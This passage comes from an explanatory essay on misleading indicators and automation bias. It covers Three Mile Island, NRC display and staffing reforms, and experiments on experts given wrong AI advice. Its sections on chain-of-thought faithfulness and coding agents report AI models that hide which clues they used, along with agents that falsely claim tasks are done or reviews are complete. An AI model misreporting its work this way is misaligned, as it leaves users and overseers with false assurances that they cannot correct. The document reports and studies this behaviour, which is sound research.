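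All thirty models were more likely to disclose that they had followed a clue when the clue was wrong than when it was correct, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Users may find this somewhat reassuring, because wrong clues lead to wrong answers. Part of the gap has a harmless explanation, since a model that sees a correct clue may have solved the problem itself on its second attempt. When Redwood Research removed the questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the gap fell to 19 points.

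The exact percentages are uncertain. Many of the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out an admission that the model used the clue. Another language model usually judges whether the reasoning relied on the clue, and Redwood Research got very different results for DeepSeek-R1 from an older judge and a newer one. Redwood also failed to reproduce the earlier study's figure for how often DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong clues. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

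Written reasoning can also include steps that the model did not take. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Researchers traced its internal calculations and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the solution would end at 4.

The problem also occurs without planted clues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which a model could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one answer must be wrong, so the model probably did not reach both by comparing X and Y.

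Unlike a gauge, written reasoning can be part of the process it describes, like notes on scrap paper. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when the problem needs more computation and when developers have trained the model for reasoning. In a 2026 report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning was a good reflection of what the model went on to do. A user can therefore learn a lot from reading the reasoning, but an influence it doesn't mention may still have affected the answer.

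### "Done" and "tests passed"

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, then writes a report for the person who assigned it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied reports from real projects. In one case, a program kept failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added commands to create them and reported that the tables would now be there. But the routine that received the commands discarded them all because each block began with a comment. The agent had reported the result the commands were meant to produce, and the user discovered that they had failed when the same errors came back.

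Other cases match the remaining mechanisms fairly well:

- *A proxy.* An agent rebuilt a plug-in and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plug-in should start normally. With the real program it froze.
- *A limited range.* An agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again. A default applies only when nothing else sets the number, and the search page always asked for 100.
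- *Something like a mode.* An agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it described the old version, which was still running. The word "healthy" changed its meaning with the version, much as the digits in the A320's window did with the mode.

These reports often combine a correct indicator with a false statement. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The test result was correct but misleading, because the tests did not check where the changes went. The report "Done" was false. An agent can write that word whatever has happened, since no sensor or circuit produces it.

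Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports, each from a different session of real work, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37 percent). A claim counted as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or did not support it, so some of these claims may have been true by luck. The rate is also a poor measure of harm, because an unfaithful claim can be as minor as a miscounted list.

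In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had done the work they reported. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payment service, and checked which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. This rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

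The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which shows what the false assurance cost:

| What happened in the run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent saw at least part of every file | 32% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a full review | 58% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 42% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that reported a gap in their review missed the most, but their users knew that somebody still had to check the rest. Users had no such warning when an agent falsely claimed a full review.

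The 68 percent applies only to the five kinds of task that Smyth and colleagues used. They made these tasks demanding on purpose, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Reports of failure seem more trustworthy than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports of completion but none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol described what its final program produced, although it had never run that version.

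Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 left flawed code unmentioned much less often than any of the company's earlier models. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its test was different from the one in which the later Claude Opus 5 did best but still misled in most of its incomplete reviews.

### What users can do with an AI aid that they cannot do with a light

An electrician could have worked out what the relief valve's light meant from a wiring diagram, without opening or closing the valve. A learned model has no such diagram because, although engineers choose its general structure, training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody labels what each number does.

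Researchers can reconstruct some of the steps a model takes to produce its output. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found invented reasoning that a reader could not have detected in the text. But such methods are not yet dependable. *Would this change your answer?* tests explanations of models' behaviour by changing the input and observing the result. On one small model, Qwen3-8B, interpretability tools gave no improvement.

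An agent is easier to check than the model inside it, because the agent leaves a record of the commands it ran and the files it opened. Smyth and colleagues used only such records to detect files that agents had not read.

An AI aid, unlike an indicator light, can also answer a user's questions. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures how much this could help by comparing answers based on an agent's full working record with answers to the same questions based on its reports alone. Answers based on the full record scored 40.7 percentage points higher, and 34.8 points higher even when the agent's repair had passed hidden tests. An agent may therefore be able to explain a workaround when asked, even though its report gives the supervisor no reason to ask.

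Answers to such questions can be wrong too. Yang and colleagues built their catalogue of unfaithful claims only from disputes that ended with the agent admitting the error, so the catalogue cannot show how often an agent would defend a false claim.

Accuracy makes a bigger difference. The relief valve's light had no opinion about the reactor, so the crew would have lost almost nothing by ignoring it. An AI aid may be right more often than the person using it. Suppose an aid gets 90 percent of yes-or-no cases right and a doctor 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases:

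| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 720 | 180 |
| **Aid wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the aid disagree in 260 cases, and the aid is right in 180 of them. A doctor who always overruled the aid would get 800 cases right, and one who always accepted its answer would get 900. A doctor who could tell which of them was right in each disagreement would get 980. To get those extra 80 cases right, the doctor must recognize when the aid is wrong, with little to go on except the case itself and the aid's score, heat map or explanation. Trials of physicians using AI test how well they can do this.

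### A display that was simply false

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during ear, nose and throat operations. In September 2023 its supplier, Acclarent, began a recall of 141 units because the screen showed the tip of certain models of curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recorded the recall in *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). The FDA gave the cause as a change in the software's design and did not mention AI.

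This display was false, rather than correct but misleading, because a surgeon who understood what the screen was supposed to show would still have been wrong about the tip. Training could not have fixed that, but a software update could. Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had installed the update.

Acclarent added AI to TruDi in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries from the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 since. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of those reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing and blame the AI.

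Nobody has shown that the AI caused these injuries. The FDA warns that such reports are often incomplete and that several can describe the same incident. Reuters does not say how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, so readers cannot calculate a rate from its counts. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. Acclarent described the AI as software that identifies parts of the anatomy and finds a path between two points, which is different from showing where a tool is.

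The recall concerned particular curettes and one software version. Neither the FDA nor Reuters connects the fault behind it to the strokes, so it does not supply the missing evidence.

### AI in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants took up AI quickly in 2026, mostly for paperwork. Nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have been offered it and most have adopted it, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The language models search records and help staff prepare documents for regulators. The two main products "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", according to IEEE Spectrum.

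One of them is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August for the whole North American nuclear fleet. It searches the industry's reports of past incidents and answers questions with citations to source documents. A tool like this might have helped the crew at Three Mile Island learn about the Davis-Besse incident, if someone had filed a clear report and someone else had thought to ask about it. Its citations let readers check where a statement came from, but not whether it applies to their problem. The company also planned to test a troubleshooting guide later in the year.

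Another product, Equipment AI, is closer to operations. Nuclearn (2026) launched it in July to help staff diagnose faults and manage alarms as they happen, using sensor readings, maintenance records, operators' logs and procedures. The company says several plants already use it and that it has improved response times, but gives no figures. The product can affect what people believe about the plant, especially if it helps them decide which alarms to ignore, though nothing in its description suggests that it can move a valve or start a pump.

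The drain pipe at Three Mile Island had run hot for weeks before the accident, so an aid that learned from the plant's records could reasonably have classified a hot pipe as a nuisance that morning.

Engineers are also working on automatic reactor control. In September 2026, Patel reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that Purdue University engineers had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States. Idaho National Laboratory plans to demonstrate an autonomous reactor run by AI in a project called PROMETHEUS, according to POWER Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. The US Department of Energy, which backs the project, says it intends to use "explainable AI" in designing, licensing, building and operating reactors.

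## Experiments on experts given wrong automated advice

Accident investigators blamed operators' complacency long before anyone measured it in a controlled experiment. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it this way in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty volunteers ran a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The volunteers were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

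For some volunteers, the system's reliability stayed constant, with either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions caught. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with constant automation caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with changing automation caught about four fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Other volunteers, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly all malfunctions at any level of reliability. People could therefore see the malfunctions, but had stopped looking for them when they had other work to do.

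Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied advice as well as monitoring in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

The aid's failures led to two types of mistake. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. When the aid did not flag an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed that the instructions were wrong.

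The aid's silence correctly indicated that the aid had detected nothing, but it misled the students, who took it to mean that nothing had happened.

### How often should an operator look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. An operator with several jobs can't watch one gauge all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers need a standard for how often the operator should have looked.

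As a rough illustration of such a standard, suppose 16 malfunctions occur in ten minutes, and each one the automation misses stays visible for ten seconds. If the automation misses two, a malfunction is visible for 20 of the 600 seconds, so one glance in 30 will find one. If it misses seven, about one glance in nine will. With the better system, looking at the gauges is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a malfunction is more than 30 times the harm a glance does to steering.

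Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people looked less often with constant automation than with changing automation, but not which group was closer to looking the right amount. The volunteers with changing automation may have looked too often. This objection applies less to the students who followed wrong instructions, because although always checking a very reliable aid wastes effort, following a false instruction in flight can do enough harm to justify a glance at the gauges.

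### Doctors whose AI was wrong half the time

Students may be easier to mislead than professionals. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

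| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the other three averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, about 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their scores on the altered cases fell by an average of about 40 points.

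The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from a colleague has the same effect. Anyone who gives an adviser some weight will do worse when the adviser is wrong, and the trial compared only right advice with wrong advice. It therefore measured what errors in the advice cost, but not whether they cost more because they came from a computer. (Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning cue on 72 AI-trained physicians.)

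To settle the dispute, researchers would need to add two groups of doctors who receive the same right and wrong advice, word for word, but believe it comes from a colleague. The effect of the source would then be:

extra harm from AI = (score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right advice from a colleague − score with wrong advice from a colleague)

If wrong advice lowers scores by 14 points regardless of its source, the source makes no difference, and Zwaan and colleagues are right. Adding a group that gets no advice would show whether doctors do worse with flawed advice than with none.

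### The same advice under another name

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an algorithm.

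| Fair grade | Source of the suggested 5 | Average distance of the teachers' grades from the fair grade |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.4 points |
| 8 | Algorithm | 1.6 points |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.9 points |
| 2 | Algorithm | 1.8 points |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the label added 0.3 points to their error, an increase of 22 percent. When the grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

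A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. When the harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers were 1.4 points off on average, so the algorithm's label added fairly little to an already large error. This mostly supports Zwaan and colleagues. But the experiment had no group without a suggested grade, so some of the 1.4 points may reflect how these teachers grade anyway.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh algorithm because it seemed competent. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and on average the teachers rated the algorithm as less competent than the colleague, even when its grade was harsh.

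Danish family doctors gave AI too little weight in an experiment reported by Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*. The researchers presented 372 doctors with written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection, saw a result from either a dipstick (the usual quick urine test) or an AI tool, and estimated the chance again. The researchers told them that both methods detected 80 percent of infections and correctly cleared 60 percent of patients without one. The doctors' estimates moved 41 percent less when the result came from the AI, and about a third of the doctors practically ignored it.

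The stated accuracy gives the weight that each result deserved:

likelihood ratio of a positive result = 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2

likelihood ratio of a negative result = 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3

A negative result should therefore change a doctor's mind more than a positive one. The doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result.

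The doctors also counted some evidence twice. In one part of the experiment, they saw both the AI's prediction and the dipstick result, after learning that the AI had already used the dipstick in its prediction. If a doctor starts at 50 percent, a positive AI prediction should raise the estimate to 67 percent, and a positive dipstick should then leave it unchanged. A doctor who treats the dipstick as new evidence will go to 80 percent. The two position estimates on the *Royal Majesty* were also not independent of each other.

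In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

These results suggest that experts can trust AI too little as well as too much. An experiment that only plants errors in the advice would make the sceptical Danish doctors look good, because someone who ignores an aid can't be misled by it. To detect excessive scepticism, researchers also have to count how often people reject correct advice.

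### When patients' outcomes contradicted the AI

In ordinary work, doctors see what happens to their patients and might learn from this that an aid is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new treatment and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

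In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, patients labelled "highly sensitive" recovered at the same rates as the others, 70 percent with treatment and 20 percent without. The physicians treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They then rated how well the treatment worked in each group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

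The physicians' own choices help explain why they didn't discover the error. The table shows how many recoveries an average physician would have seen at these rates.

| AI's label | Patients | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Recovered without treatment | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 30 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Low sensitivity | 30 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 14.4 |

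More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, as the label implied, but only because the physicians had treated more of them. Every outcome on the screen was correct, but together they seemed to confirm a false label. To recognize that the label was false, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, 70 percent of whom recovered in both groups.

Even that comparison was not decisive. Suppose a physician took the labels to mean that treatment would cure 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other. The recoveries among treated patients in the table are only about three times as probable if the true rate is 70 percent in both groups as they are if the labels are right. A physician who began 90 percent sure of the labels should still have been about 75 percent sure at the end. So it was not obviously unreasonable to keep believing the labels in the first experiment.

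In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians each left about 25 patients untreated on average, so they had plenty of evidence that patients did just as well without the drug. They still rated its effectiveness, which was actually zero, at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

Some physicians may have misunderstood the question and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered instead of the difference the drug made. That percentage was 70, and the average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70 in both experiments. This misunderstanding can't explain the lower ratings for the other group, because its treated patients recovered just as often.

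Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The disease was invented, so the physicians could not use their medical knowledge, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a person. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public in a study that did not attribute the labels to an AI, which suggests that a label from any apparent authority might have the same effect.

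### Pathologists who got closer on average

Whether an aid helps can depend on how researchers score the answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who examine tissue samples professionally, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images unaided and, after a two-week break, judged them again with estimates from a real AI program. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

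One type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert's answer moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, but 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. With no time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Two made-up images show how both results can be true, if an expert settles halfway between their own estimate and the AI's:

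| | True figure | Expert alone | AI | Expert with AI | Error alone | Error with AI | Side of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 22% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2 | 8 | Right, then wrong |
| Image B | 50% | 30% | 60% | 45% | 20 | 5 | Right both times |

The average error falls from 11 to 6.5 points, but the only estimate that crosses 25 percent moves to the wrong side. Which measure matters more depends on how the estimates are used. For the DNA test, a small error near 25 percent can be worse than a large one far from it.

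The experts settled about halfway between their own first estimate and the AI's. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a suggested number, but they also cite the view that moving halfway towards good independent advice is generally rational. The experts gave poor AI estimates less weight but did not disregard them.

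Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, but the countdown raised the average error in those cases from 19.4 to 27.8 points, probably because the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. More experienced experts relied on it less.

The 38 harmful switches amount to about 7 percent of all the estimates made with the AI. That total includes images on which the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, experts who had been right must have switched to a wrong estimate more than 7 percent of the time. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, though. People who judge the same image twice by eye rarely give exactly the same number, and no group repeated the task without help to show how often estimates would have changed from right to wrong anyway.

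### Language models that trust their tools

A language model can also be in the operator's position, reading the output of an instrument it did not build. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models short pieces of computer code and asked whether each had a security flaw. With the code came notes from an analysis tool, which listed the risky operations and said what checks protected them. The researchers falsified some notes in one of two ways:

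- *A false assurance* stated that a missing safety check was present. One such note cited line 12 as a check on a number, when line 12 only ended the function.
- *A false alarm* stated that an existing check was missing.

The models could detect either falsehood by reading the code. The researchers compared the models' answers with those the models gave when the notes on the same operations were true.

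False assurances misled many of the models. Deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the flaws with true notes and 64 percent with false assurances, while glm-5.2 and kimi-k3 each lost 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any of the 11 model configurations. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79 percent of the safe code with false alarms and 67 percent with true notes. An alarm seems to have led the model to look for the check, which it then found.

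The models' written answers fit this explanation. By an automatic count of phrases, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. But when Liu and Gao asked it to check each statement in the notes separately, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. It had left so many false assurances undisputed mainly because it had not checked them, much as the volunteers had stopped watching their gauges.

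After noticing this pattern in four configurations, the researchers wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. False assurances again shifted the models' verdicts more than false alarms did, both on average and in six of the seven models. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called nearly everything unsafe, so neither kind of note had much effect on it.

At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's light worked like a false assurance. But the comparison between models and people has limits. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions to act, which suggests that people do not always check a claim that something is wrong. The tested models came from four Chinese developers and judged each piece of code on its own, so other models, or the same ones given a whole program to search, may behave differently.

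### When deference still pays

Planted errors show what wrong advice costs. Whether an aid is worth using also depends on how much its right advice helps, and on how often it gives each:

net effect = (share of advice that is right × gain when right) − (share that is wrong × loss when wrong)

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, gives rough rates. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Suppose that every decision is yes or no, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, and that the same clinicians would get 70 percent of cases right without the aid.

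When the aid is right, they get 83 percent of cases right, a gain of 13 points. When it is wrong, they get 50 percent right, a loss of 20 points. For an aid that is right 90 percent of the time:

net effect = (0.9 × 13.3) − (0.1 × 20) = 12 − 2 = 10 points

| How often the aid is right | Clinician alone | Clinician who judges each recommendation | Clinician who always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
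| 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

With these numbers, the aid helps if it is right more than 60 percent of the time. Above 75 percent, the clinicians would do better to accept every recommendation than to judge each one themselves. In 1,000 cases with the 90 percent aid, they would catch 50 wrong recommendations but reject 150 correct ones. They would therefore make fewer mistakes if they deferred more, even though accepting half of all wrong advice looks like serious automation bias.

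This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. With the 90 percent aid, clinicians who judge each recommendation gain 12 points and lose 2, so the benefit disappears if a mistake the aid causes is more than six times as harmful as one it prevents. The calculation also assumes that clinicians alone do equally well on the cases the aid gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the aid mostly fails on cases that clinicians also find hard, its errors cause fewer additional mistakes than the table suggests.

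*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, some of whom could consult a language model. Those who could scored 71.4 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for those with only conventional resources. That gain already reflects any harm from the model's errors. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they would probably have done better on these cases by deferring to it more.

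In Qazi and colleagues' later trial, physicians given AI advice with planted errors still scored 73.3 percent, while the group without AI in the earlier trial scored 42.6 percent. The 14-point loss could therefore mislead anyone who took it as the net effect of using AI. The comparison doesn't prove that advice with errors in half the cases is better than none, because the two trials had different participants and possibly different cases.

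An aid that is right 90 percent of the time overall can also be less accurate than clinicians for some patients, such as those with old lung scars in the earlier example. If it is right only half the time for such a group, the clinicians in the table would get 70 percent of those cases right on their own and 50 percent by always accepting its advice.

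## Changes to displays, crews and rules, and whether they work

Within four months of the accident at Three Mile Island, an NRC task force drew up 23 requirements for American reactors. According to its *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979), the members voted on them one at a time and relied on "engineering evaluation and qualitative professional judgment". They thought later studies were unlikely to overturn their choices. About 70 plants were running, so waiting years for experiments would also have been risky.

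Judgement can still go wrong. In April 1979 the NRC told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep some of the circulation pumps running after emergency injection started. In July it told them to stop all of these pumps, because new calculations had shown that running pumps would drive more water out of the hole during some small leaks. The April rule suited the accident that had just happened but not every leak.

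### Showing what the valve and the water are doing

The relief valve's indicator light at Three Mile Island had shown only what the valve had been commanded to do, so the NRC required plants to indicate whether the valve was actually open. The NRC's *Discussion of TMI Lessons Learned Short Term Requirements* let plants choose between detecting the valve's position and detecting flow in its discharge pipe. It also called for an alarm, and for equipment that could survive the conditions that open the valve.

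If the valve breaks, as it did at Beznau, a flow detector would still respond to the escaping steam, while a position sensor might not. Many plants fitted acoustic monitors, which detect flow by picking up the vibration of steam rushing through the pipe.

The earlier example of the relief valve's light shows how much a real state indication is worth. Suppose the chance of a stuck valve is 2 percent, and the sensor is right 99 times in 100 whether the valve is open or closed. If it shows "open":

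odds = 1/49 × 99 = 99/49, or a chance of about 67 percent

The old light would have left the chance at 2 percent.

The NRC also required a display of the emergency water flow to each steam generator. At Three Mile Island the panel had shown that the pumps were running while closed valves blocked the water. A flow meter would have read zero, whichever valve was closed.

Another requirement was a *subcooling meter*, which shows how far the water in the loop is from boiling:

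margin = boiling temperature at the present pressure − actual temperature

Suppose the gauge pressure has fallen to 1,400 pounds per square inch and the water is at 580°F. Water at that pressure boils at about 588°F, so the meter shows 8°F. An operator who sees this knows that the loop is about to boil, even if the pressurizer looks full.

Once the water boils, its temperature stays at the boiling point, so the meter shows a margin of zero whether the loop has lost a little water or half of it. The NRC told plants to train operators not to rely on the meter alone. It also asked for instruments that, unlike the pressurizer gauge, would warn of poor cooling in advance, work whether the circulation pumps were running or stopped, and cover the full range from normal operation to a completely uncovered core.

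In 1982 the NRC added two broader requirements. Utilities had to provide a *safety parameter display*, a single screen of the variables that show whether the chain reaction is under control, the core is being cooled, the cooling system is intact and radioactive material is contained. They also had to review their control rooms. A review team listed the operators' tasks in an emergency, worked out what information and controls each task needed, and checked whether the panels provided them.

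Such a review can show that a needed display is missing, and the utility can then add it. The number of faults it finds doesn't measure how much fixing them will help crews diagnose the next accident. New displays also need maintenance, and new alarms compete for attention with the hundred or so a crew may already face.

Plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors made one of the simplest changes without adding a display. They lowered the pressure at which the reactor shuts down and raised the pressure at which the relief valve opens. The reactor now normally shuts down first, so the valve opens less often and has fewer chances to stick.

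### Responding to symptoms before naming the fault

Emergency procedures in 1979 were mostly written for particular events. The crew decided what had gone wrong, then followed the instructions for that event. If the diagnosis was wrong, following those instructions carefully could make things worse.

The procedures that replaced them start from symptoms. At plants designed by Westinghouse, for example, operators regularly check six safety functions in a fixed order, beginning with whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. If a function is failing, they act to restore it even if they don't know the cause. They still try to diagnose the event, but protecting the core no longer depends on getting the diagnosis right.

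In April 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC introduced an early version of this approach. It told plants to leave the injection pumps on for at least 20 minutes, and until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. The rule is close to the one Bert Dunn had proposed inside Babcock & Wilcox 14 months earlier. If the Three Mile Island crew had followed it, they would have kept the pumps on and protected the core, even if they never suspected the relief valve.

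The physics therefore gives good support for this change, even without a trial. But the change means crews will sometimes inject water into a reactor that isn't leaking, as Frank Walters had feared. The procedures also don't cover every fault, as the crews in Roth and colleagues' simulator study found.

### An engineer on every shift

The NRC required a *shift technical advisor* on every shift to provide a fresh look like Brian Mehler's. The advisor must have a degree or equivalent in science or engineering and special training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor diagnoses abnormal events and advises the shift supervisor, but doesn't operate the controls or supervise the operators. The NRC preferred that the same person study incidents at other plants between emergencies, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse in 1977 would reach the control room.

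The NRC wanted advisors to be free from duties connected with the plant's commercial operation, so that the pressure to produce electricity wouldn't distort their judgement. It decided that independence from the operations staff was also desirable, but not necessary. A plant could not appoint the shift supervisor's immediate boss as the advisor. The advisor had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes of a call, but could sleep on site until called.

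These rules leave a difficult choice, because an advisor who sits with the crew all night may come to share its misunderstanding, while one who arrives after ten minutes needs a briefing, which can pass on the same mistake, as George Kunder's briefing did.

Staffing is the main cost. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks once holidays and training are included. Longer shifts reduce the number, and from 1985 the NRC formally allowed a qualified shift supervisor to double as the advisor. That saved a post but left one person doing both jobs in an emergency. A 1992 NRC study of operating events raised the concern that people with both jobs could be too busy to take an overall view and advise.

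Nobody seems to have tested whether the advisor helps by comparing similar crews with and without one. The case for the post therefore rests mainly on judgement and on general evidence that a fresh viewpoint can break a fixation.

### Davis-Besse again, 1985

A second accident at Davis-Besse put several of these remedies to the test. On 9 June 1985 the plant lost all the water supply to its steam generators, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened three times. The third time, it stuck open. The NRC's investigation, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant on June 9, 1985*, found that the new equipment and the new post had contributed little:

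- *The safety parameter display* was out of order. Both of its channels had failed before the event began.
- *The acoustic monitor* on the relief valve was available, but the operator did not look at it. He looked at another indicator, which showed that the valve was closed.
- *The shift technical advisor* was on a 24-hour shift and reached the control room when the worst was over.

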